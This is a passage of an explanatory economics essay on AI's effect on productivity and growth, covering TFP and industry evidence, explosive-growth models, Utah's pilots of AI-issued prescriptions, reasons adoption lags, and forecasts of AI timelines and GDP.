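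Luck cites an estimate of TFP from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes changes in how hard firms work their existing staff and equipment. This measure grew by only 0.07 per cent over the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5 per cent. Nearly all the growth in output per hour must therefore have come from sources that this measure excludes, such as more equipment per hour of work, a more skilled mix of workers or more intensive use of both.

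If AI were making workers much more capable, adjusted TFP should have grown faster than this. But nobody can directly observe how hard people work, so the adjustment is uncertain, and a single year's figure can be far off. TFP also leaves out any benefit from extra equipment, including data centres, and it misses the procedures firms create when they redesign work. The figure is good evidence against a large boom by early 2026, but not against a gain of a few tenths of a percentage point. It also predates the strong third quarter.

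CSIS also compared industries and found that those that had kept the most surplus workers later had the largest slowdowns in growth in hours worked. None of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries had these slowdowns or where productivity growth sped up. But the industry data on productivity end in 2024, when AI assisted only about 4 per cent of American working hours, so only a very large effect would show up in them.

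### Other reasons for faster growth

The timing of the acceleration in productivity rules out AI as its only cause. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) reports that only 4.4 per cent of American companies used AI in 2023, when the acceleration was already under way. In the paper's main calculation, industries that used AI heavily had faster productivity growth after 2021. The result was weaker with a different starting date, as one would expect if something else caused much of the difference.

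Weak hiring makes the productivity figures harder to interpret. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output rose by 2.6 per cent and hours worked by only 0.2 per cent. Firms may be hiring less because AI helps their existing staff do more, or because of high interest rates or uncertainty. Research on Swedish population records and 4.6 million job advertisements, described in ProMarket, attributes the overall fall in vacancies to monetary policy. AI did change who got hired. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that jobs for young people declined in occupations exposed to AI, but no faster in workplaces that had adopted chatbots than in those that had not.

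AI investment can also raise GDP before anyone benefits from using AI. When a company builds a data centre, the building counts as output in the year of construction, although imported chips do not add to GDP. Output per hour rises only if such projects add proportionally more to output than to hours worked. For example, if they add 1 per cent to national output and 0.5 per cent to hours, output per hour rises by about 0.5 per cent, even if every office works as before. The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so economists cannot simply subtract this effect.

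Most of the productivity growth has come from a small part of the economy. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) ranks industries by how much they contributed between mid-2022 and mid-2025. The lowest-ranked industries, which make up about 64 per cent of the economy, together contributed nothing. The four largest contributors were information, professional services, property and retail, though relatively few retailers use AI. A general-purpose technology such as AI might well help a few industries first, but many other changes might also do this.

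Çakır Melek and Miller also found that productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 points higher. This appears to contradict Luck's results because they measured how fast each industry's productivity was growing, while Luck measured whether that growth had sped up. Productivity in software and information firms was growing quickly long before chatbots, so a link between AI use and growth alone is weak evidence that AI raised productivity. When Çakır Melek and Miller looked at how industries' contributions to productivity growth had changed since the 2010s, AI use explained less than 3 per cent of the differences between industries.

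Syverson ran a version of this test and found a positive link that could easily be due to chance. The link was more than twice as strong without retail, but he warned against relying on a result that depends on dropping a case that doesn't fit.

The surveys of workers and executives give a rough idea of how much AI could have added. The share of working hours that American workers say AI saves them rose by 0.6 percentage points in the seven quarters to mid-2026. If they used all of the saved time as productively as the rest of their working hours, AI added about 0.35 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The executives' estimate of 0.29 per cent over three years comes to 0.1 points a year. Productivity growth has sped up by 0.7 to 0.8 points, so AI probably explains less than half of the increase. People may overestimate the time they save, but these figures also leave out the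 work AI does unattended.

### Telling a J-curve from a small effect

Small gains in firms and weak TFP growth would fit either a J-curve or a technology that speeds up some tasks but adds little to final output. Strong national growth cannot show which explanation is right, because it may have other causes, but more specific measurements could.

| What to measure | If firms are on a J-curve | If the effect is small |
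|---|---|---|
| Output per hour at firms that spent heavily on AI training and redesign, compared with similar firms that did not | Little or no gain at first, then a growing lead | No lasting lead |
| Working time that staff spend on redesign | Large and rising, before it levels off | Small throughout |
| Software releases and use | Catch up as firms speed up reviewing and testing | Hardly rise, even as coding activity grows |
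| Productivity growth in industries that use AI most | Rises above its own earlier rate | Stays near its earlier rate |

If AI takes as long as computers did to raise productivity, firms that reorganised in 2025 should pull ahead of the others between about 2029 and 2032. Researchers in Denmark could probably make this comparison sooner than those in most other countries, because they can link Humlum and Vestergaard's survey to firms' accounts once figures for later years are available.

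Surveys of working time could provide an answer earlier, within two or three years. If they showed few people doing redesign work, hidden investment could not explain the weak figures.

Economists can at least use national data to test the surplus-worker explanation, since firms can release surplus staff only once. If that was the main cause of the faster productivity growth, growth should fall back towards 1.5 per cent a year when hiring recovers. If productivity still rises by more than 2 per cent a year once hours worked are growing normally, Luck's explanation will look much weaker. AI will then be a more likely cause if productivity growth has sped up in the industries that use it most.

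## Whether AI that does the work itself shortens the delay

An AI tool, such as the assistant that suggests replies to support agents, still needs a person to decide what to do with each suggestion, whereas an AI worker takes an assignment and returns the finished result. AI workers remove the wait for a new generation to grow up, but they make the wait for new capital more important. Economists and AI researchers disagree most about how quickly firms would hand over the work and how much the remaining human tasks would hold back output.

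AI can so far do only a small part of most jobs unaided. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, videos and web apps, and human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent did at least as well as the professional in 2.5 per cent of projects when the test came out, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later did so in 15.8 per cent.

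In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the newer Fable 5.2, tasks from its own staff's work. *Our latest work* reports that none met the group's standard for its employees. Even so, in a survey listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five American workers said that AI now did work they had once given to a coworker or contractor.

### Copies instead of generations

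A school reform takes 27.5 years to deliver half its gain to the workforce, because able school-leavers replace older workers slowly. AI avoids this delay because once a developer has trained a system that can do a job, firms can run as many copies as they have computers for, and a better version can replace all the copies at once.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that employers have to hire people with a wide range of ability but can copy whichever AI system performs best. The cost of training that system is also spread over every copy.

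Demography still affects the people whose work AI takes over. Some of them would have to retrain or move, and a 55-year-old accountant may never do either. In GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, displaced workers either move to other tasks at once or leave the labour force for good. *GATE* (2025), the paper that describes the model, lists this as a weakness, because retraining and job searches take time.

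### The number of AI workers depends on chips

In the textbook growth model, a country can invest in more machines but not in more people. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE, notes that with AI, investment can expand labour too. The size of the AI workforce then depends on how many chips, data centres and power stations companies have built.

Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models. Since an agent can work all 168 hours of the week, these agents could work as many hours as 140 to 720 million people working 40-hour weeks. The American labour force is about 165 million people. An hour of an agent's work is often worth much less than an hour of a person's, but the number of machines will probably not be the main obstacle in the first few years.

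This kind of capital is also growing quickly. Epoch AI calculates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, doubling about every five and a half months. In the textbook model, machines and buildings take 14 years to complete half of their adjustment.

The stock can grow this fast partly because it is still a small share of the economy. Investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks rose from 0.7 to 1.4 per cent of American GDP by early 2026. Four more doublings would take it to 22 per cent, about as much as the country's total investment now. Long before that, AI companies would be competing with the rest of the economy for builders, equipment and savings.

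Chip factories are already short of capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* finds that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 per cent of the world's advanced chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. Little is left to divert from other products, so further growth requires new factories.

Data centres' electricity use is growing much more slowly than their computing capacity. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, up from about 485 in 2025, which is growth of about 16 per cent a year. The agency says that slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment limit the expansion, and that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now supply. For the capacity to run agents to keep multiplying each year, most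 of the increase will have to come from chips and models that use less energy for the same work.

AI needs robots as well as chips to do physical jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an advanced industrial robot at about $100,000 and expect it to fall as production grows. Firms would still have to build the robots and the factories that make them, so the wait for capital would probably be longer for physical work than for office work.

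### Three models of very fast growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as growth of more than 30 per cent a year in world output. They ask what it would take for an economy to grow that fast without any new inventions, just by building more machines and more AI workers. Their condition is

*c* ≤ $150,000 · *s*^(10/7)

where *c* is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work and *s* is the share of income that the economy saves. If the economy saves 20 per cent, an AI worker must cost no more than about $15,000. They estimated the actual cost at $15,000 too, using chip prices from 2023 and a common estimate of how much computing a human brain does.

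The condition therefore only just holds. If the brain does ten times as much computing, which is within the range of estimates, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to save its entire income. The formula also leaves out wear. If 30 per cent of chips and machines wore out each year, the economy would have to save about 40 per cent of its income. This is the more realistic figure, since Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that chips last three years, and only a few East Asian countries have saved that much. But Erdil and Besiroglu also expected chip prices to halve every two and a half years, which would make AI workers ten times cheaper in about eight years.

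Allowing for delays of a few years between paying for equipment and using it lowered the growth rate only slightly. The result depends far more on the assumption that AI can do whatever a worker does.

Growth could be faster still if AI workers also do research. More output would then pay for more researchers, whose ideas would raise output again. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that 1 per cent more research eventually raises productivity by about 0.32 per cent. With that estimate, growth keeps accelerating as long as 1 per cent more machines and AI workers raise output by more than 0.68 per cent. The usual assumption is that output rises by 1 per cent, though a shortage of land or energy could make the gain smaller.

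Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) introduces a model that covers the whole chain from investment to output. In the model, spending on chips and research produces more computing power, which lets AI take over more tasks, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. The model includes the cost of expanding chip production quickly and allows for tasks that are hard to replace. The paper reports growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average of 3 per cent, or 6 to 60 per cent a year, over roughly a decade.

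GATE's result depends on the assumptions that AI can eventually do every task with enough computing power, and that it can do so without robots or other special equipment. In the model, the speed of automation depends mainly on the gap between the computing power needed to start automating work and the amount needed to finish.

The model also has one planner who makes every investment decision for the world and, in the basic version, knows how AI will develop. With the standard settings, this planner immediately puts 20 per cent of world output into AI. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* explains that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so automating their work justifies a very large investment. The best level of investment for 2025 was calculated to be $25 trillion. Real investors have spent far less because they don't know whether the automation will work or who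 will profit from it. Epoch AI calls the predicted investment unrealistic and advises against treating the model's numbers as forecasts.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computing they require. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises at a steady rate. In one scenario machines can do every task after 20 years, and in another after five. Both figures come from a remark by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Growth is then about ten times as fast as in the ordinary scenario, where some tasks always remain too difficult for machines. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) puts growth in the ordinary scenario at about 2 per cent a year.

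The date of full automation is thus an input to their model, which cannot be used to predict whether it will come in five years or fifty. The model is more useful for studying the part of the delay that comes from capital. Output must lie between two paths, one where the capital stock never changes and one where it adjusts at once. If automation moves faster than investment, people compete with machines for scarce capital, and wages can collapse before machines can do every task.

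GATE doesn't model legal limits on using AI. The paper mentions laws that reserve the work of lawyers and judges for people as an example of a bottleneck it leaves out. Erdil and Besiroglu do consider regulation, but think it unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because countries would compete for such a valuable technology much as they have competed for nuclear weapons. They recall that England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out, and England gave up the bans by the 1840s. This is good evidence that a country can't keep a technology to itself, but weaker evidence that a medical regulator couldn't restrict AI, since the regulator only has to control what hospitals in one country may do.

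### The last tasks are worth the most

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output would rise 100-fold if machines did 90 per cent of tasks at almost no cost and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a tenfold rise for the same numbers.

The difference comes from what happens to the displaced workers. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that all of them move to the remaining tenth of tasks, which then gets ten times as much human work. If the displaced workers can't do those tasks, the gain is closer to tenfold. Workers' ability to change jobs may therefore matter as much as the quality of the machines.

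The table applies Erdil and Besiroglu's formula to an economy that automates 1 per cent of its original tasks each year.

| Share of tasks automated | Years needed | Rise in output | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 50% | 50 | 4-fold | 2.8% |
| From 50 to 90% | 40 | 25-fold | 8.4% |
| From 90 to 99% | 9 | 100-fold | 67% |

Automation proceeds at the same pace throughout, but growth looks ordinary for the first fifty years. Slow early growth is therefore weak evidence that growth will stay slow. However, if people keep doing the last tenth of tasks, the outcome in the final row never occurs.

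Yearly growth depends heavily on the speed of automation. A 100-fold rise in output amounts to 30 per cent a year if it takes 18 years, but 12 per cent if it takes 40. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible period between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation. They give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100.

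### Old jobs and new firms

Firms could reorganise faster around AI workers than they did around electric motors, because AI can often do a job in its existing form. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records and tests software by operating ordinary programs on a screen. A firm can give it such work without new software or procedures.

Early electric motors saved factories little money because fuel was a small expense. Wages are a large expense, so a firm that gives a clerk's work to a cheaper AI could save a lot without any redesign, which gives it a reason to start at once.

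But this kind of replacement leaves most of the old delays inside the firm. An AI clerk still has to wait for the same manager's approval. The AI also makes mistakes that somebody has to find. Astra, for example, scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI uses a computer. A firm that wants the full benefit has to decide which results people will check and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

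AI might do much of this redesigning itself. It can write the new software, draft the procedures and test them on old cases. But a firm will still have to try a new procedure on real customers to find out whether they accept it, just as the owners of early cotton mills had to learn by trial and error.

New firms could avoid the old routines, so AI could speed up the replacement of badly organised firms, a process that greatly raised productivity in French cotton spinning. A founder who finds a good way to organise AI workers can copy the entire staff to a second branch, whereas a mill owner had to train new people. The founder still has to win customers and, in fields such as medicine and banking, get a licence.

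Large groups of AI workers would have organisational problems too. In a July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell argues that even with millions of AI researchers, progress could be limited by how well anyone can divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Nobody has much experience running such organisations.

### Why adoption can lag behind invention

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread much as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. Each happens at its own speed, so AI models can improve rapidly without the economy changing rapidly. They expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

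In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses programming as an example of how AI moves from method to use. Language models are the method, and a code editor built on them is the product. Individuals first use the editor to make simple apps. Later, people may change their habits and expect software made specially for them. Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products, and says that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful.

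The need for proven reliability could explain much of the delay. If an AI system handles *n* cases without a serious error, the upper limit on its serious error rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/*n*. After 100 such cases, the limit is still 3 per cent. To show that serious errors happen in fewer than one case in 10,000, a hospital would need about 30,000 cases without one. A hospital that may have to pay compensation for errors has good reason to wait for those cases, and a major update to the model could mean starting again.

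Meeting this requirement does not have to take decades, because AI can handle cases very quickly. A chatbot company could collect 30,000 conversations in a day. But this speed does not help with harms that take a year to appear.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that a gradual start does not show that AI resembles earlier technologies, because its effects could begin slowly and then accelerate. This is a fair point, and the table above gives one way the effects could speed up. But the reply doesn't show that hospitals or courts would move faster.

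### Permission to prescribe in Utah

Utah has introduced AI into medicine gradually. In December 2025 the state began a pilot with the start-up Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot covered 190 common drugs but excluded painkillers, injections and drugs for ADHD. A human doctor had to write the first prescription. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also barred the AI from changing anyone's treatment plan.

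In October 2026 the state went further and let an AI system from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that this pilot lasts a year and covers only treatments that patients put on their skin. The price starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Doctors check the system in three stages:

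- For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
- Up to the 500th patient, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards.
- After that, a doctor checks a sample each week.

During the first two stages the AI saves doctors little time, because a doctor still looks at every case. Output per hour of doctors' work can't rise substantially until the 501st patient, which a popular service could reach in a few weeks. Five hundred cases without a serious error would show only that such errors affect fewer than about one patient in 170, which may be enough for acne cream but would not be enough for heart drugs.

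The pilot supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that permission comes slowly and in narrow steps. But Utah moved from renewals to first prescriptions in about ten months. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state added two other pilots at the same time, for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy. This pace is faster than a lag of decades would suggest. Most of the remaining delay lies in extending permission to more serious illnesses and other states, and a single harmful mistake could slow both.

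### Proofs, programs and physical work

AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the result. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Because nobody had to trust the AI, there was almost no delay between the discovery and its acceptance.

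The proof adds almost nothing to national output for now. Someone would first have to find a use for it, turn that use into a product and sell it. Mathematics therefore shows how fast AI can discover things and have them accepted, but gives little evidence of how soon productivity will rise.

Software produces economic value more directly, but automatic tests can show only that a program runs correctly, and people have to decide whether it is worth having. This may be why AI tools have raised programmers' coding activity much more than their releases. AI failed more than four times out of five on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, where success depends on what a paying client would accept.

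This evidence gives some support to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI methods in a field can improve much faster than its output grows. But the main obstacle is often that results are hard to check, and that can change. If engineers find a reliable automatic test for work that people now judge by hand, adoption could speed up quickly. Physical work has a further limit, because a repair or a harvest takes time even if a machine can judge the result at once.

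### Forecasts of ability and forecasts of output

Forecasters disagree widely about when AI will be able to do most jobs. The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, is among those who expect it soonest. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company that had one would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

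The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Respondents estimated when AI would outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks and at no more than five times the cost. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Forecasters with a proven record of accuracy said 2047.

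Part of the gap comes from the question, since a single difficult occupation would postpone the date on its own. The panel also answered in April and May, before AI's main mathematical results of 2026. Experts on the panel had expected a Millennium Prize Problem to take much longer to solve than it did, so their later dates deserve some scepticism.

Forecasts of economic effects differ even among people who agree about what AI will be able to do. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks and do them as cheaply and reliably as people do. The median economist expected American GDP to grow by only 3.5 per cent a year in 2050 under this scenario, compared with 2.5 per cent in their main forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates in its summary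 of the survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), that the faster growth would make the economy 25 per cent larger in 2050.

GATE predicts growth of 6 to 60 per cent under similar assumptions about what AI can do. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

The table shows why we can infer so little about output from an early date for capable AI. It compares American GDP in 2050 with what it would have been at 2.5 per cent growth. The slow response is the economists' 3.5 per cent growth, and the fast response is the 20 per cent implied by Korinek and Suh's automation scenarios.

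| Capable AI arrives in | GDP in 2050, slow response | GDP in 2050, fast response |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% higher | about 37 times as high |
| 2040 | 10% higher | nearly 5 times as high |

If a country's economy responds slowly, getting capable AI in 2027 instead of 2040 adds only about 15 percentage points to the gain by 2050. A country that responds quickly ends up far richer than that, even if it doesn't get capable AI until 2040.

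Output per worker would rise somewhat more than GDP, because there would be fewer workers. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected 55 per cent of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, compared with 58 per cent in their main forecast. GDP would be 25 per cent higher than in the main forecast, and output per worker about 32 per cent higher.

Official statistics could also miss some of the growth. Epoch AI estimates that they already understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year, because they leave out most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. It thinks the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. An error of that size could hide all of the slow response that the economists expect, but not growth of 20 per cent.

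The economists supported their slow forecasts partly with the long delays before electricity and personal computers raised productivity. That comparison is fairly weak, because much of the delay with electricity was probably a wait for cheap power, and individual firms seem to have gained from computers within several years. Their stronger reasons are that power plants and data centres take years to build and that some sectors will still depend on human labour. Their forecasts were also very uncertain, with an 80 per cent range of 1 to 7 per cent for growth in 2050.
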